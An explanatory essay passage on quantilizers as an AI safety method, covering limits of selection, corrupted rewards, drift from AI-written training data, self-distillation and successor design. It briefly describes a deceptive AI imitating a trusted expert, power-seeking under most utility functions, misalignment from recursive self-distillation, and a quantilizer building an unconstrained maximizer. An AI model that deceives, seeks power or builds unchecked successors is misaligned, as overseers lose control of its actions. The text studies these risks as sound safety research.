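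The post concludes that quantilizing adds little, because a thousand samples provide only about ten bits of selection. Drawing more samples also makes the system more likely to find something that merely imitates a good person, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. One commenter replies that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems with no human base at all, and that an unsafe base is a bigger worry than the multiplication of its risk. Both points can be true. Multiplying the risk by 1,000 is tolerable if the base's risk is one in a billion, but if it is one in 1,000, the resulting bound is useless.

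Human behaviour includes rare disasters, and a widely deployed system makes far more decisions than a person does. If each human decision has a 0.0001 chance of causing a catastrophe, a system that imitates humans will cause one catastrophe per 10,000 decisions on average, even without quantilizing.

The base distribution need not come from human behavior. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent that explores every state and then settles in one chosen at random from those with a high observed reward. Suppose the observed reward is false in 100 of 10,000 states, and at least 1,000 states have an observed reward of 0.9 or more. Even if all 100 false rewards are in that group, the agent picks a state with an accurate reward at least 90% of the time, so its true reward averages at least 0.81. A maximizer might settle in a state with a false reward and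 earn nothing. But this agent has to visit every state first, so the method suits only worlds in which no state is fatal.

A base that treats all outcomes as equally likely also contains no information about what people consider normal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) classes quantilizers with such a base as "retargetable" decision rules, meaning that changing the utility function can steer them towards different outcomes. Its theory predicts that such rules tend to seek power under most utility functions. If an agent can reach most outcomes only by keeping its options open, the same is usually true of most top-ranked outcomes. A base modelled on human actions helps only to the extent that people seldom grab power in this way.

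### When the human data change

Even a base of human behaviour can start to move if developers keep refitting it to recent data, because people increasingly publish text that AI systems wrote. Suppose that a share s of each new base comes from the last quantilizer and the rest from people. If m is the base's largest possible expected cost as a multiple of the human cost, then

new m = (1 − s) + (s/q) · old m

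With q = 0.1 and an AI-written share s of 5%, m never exceeds 1.9. With s = 20%, m more than doubles each round and exceeds 1,800 after ten rounds. The base stays within a fixed limit only if s is smaller than q, so a designer who selects harder by lowering q also needs data with a smaller AI-written share.

Training on a model's own output can also narrow the base distribution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* explains that the tails disappear first, including rare but valid solutions. It cites an experiment in which self-distillation raised a Qwen model's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. Methods that select among many samples depend on the variety that was lost. Adding the new text to the original human data, rather than replacing that data, limits the damage.

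The drift can also affect safety without any harmful reward. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes models that learn from their own answers to bland feedback, which in one setting was just the word "Excellent". The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks of harmful requests, leaving out any model that wrote nonsense more than 5% of the time. They reported results from the training epoch with the highest combined validation score on those benchmarks, so the results are closer to the worst point of a run than to a typical point.

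Freezing the human data avoids all this but leaves the base unable to help with tasks that people cannot do. If people would find a certain proof once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer finds it at most once in 100,000. Guaranteeing the proof requires q = 0.000001, which could also guarantee an equally rare disaster that ranked just as high. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes feeding the system's outputs back into the model, so that the fairly good biologist it models gradually improves. The commenter doesn't know whether this would be safer than asking for a superhuman biologist directly. The post's author finds it only slightly reassuring, since a continuous path could lead from an average person to a dangerous model. This would be the value creep described earlier.

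### Successors

Demski and Garrabrant object that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or designs a successor. Building a maximizer could be an excellent way to reach high utility, and U does not penalize it.

MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper offers a partial answer. If handing the task to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer will seldom do it. For example, if people would hand over the task once in a million cases, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000. But programmers often write optimizing software to solve a problem. If they would do so 5% of the time, the same quantilizer could do it half the time.

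Formally, the cost bound already covers successors, because any harm a successor does counts toward the cost of building it, but that cost is hard to estimate. A person who launches an optimizing program today usually does little harm, since the program is weak. A more capable agent taking the same action could produce a much stronger program, so estimates based on records of human behaviour would be too low. If each successor quantilizes but uses its predecessor's behaviour as its base distribution, the cap after k generations is again 1/qᵏ.
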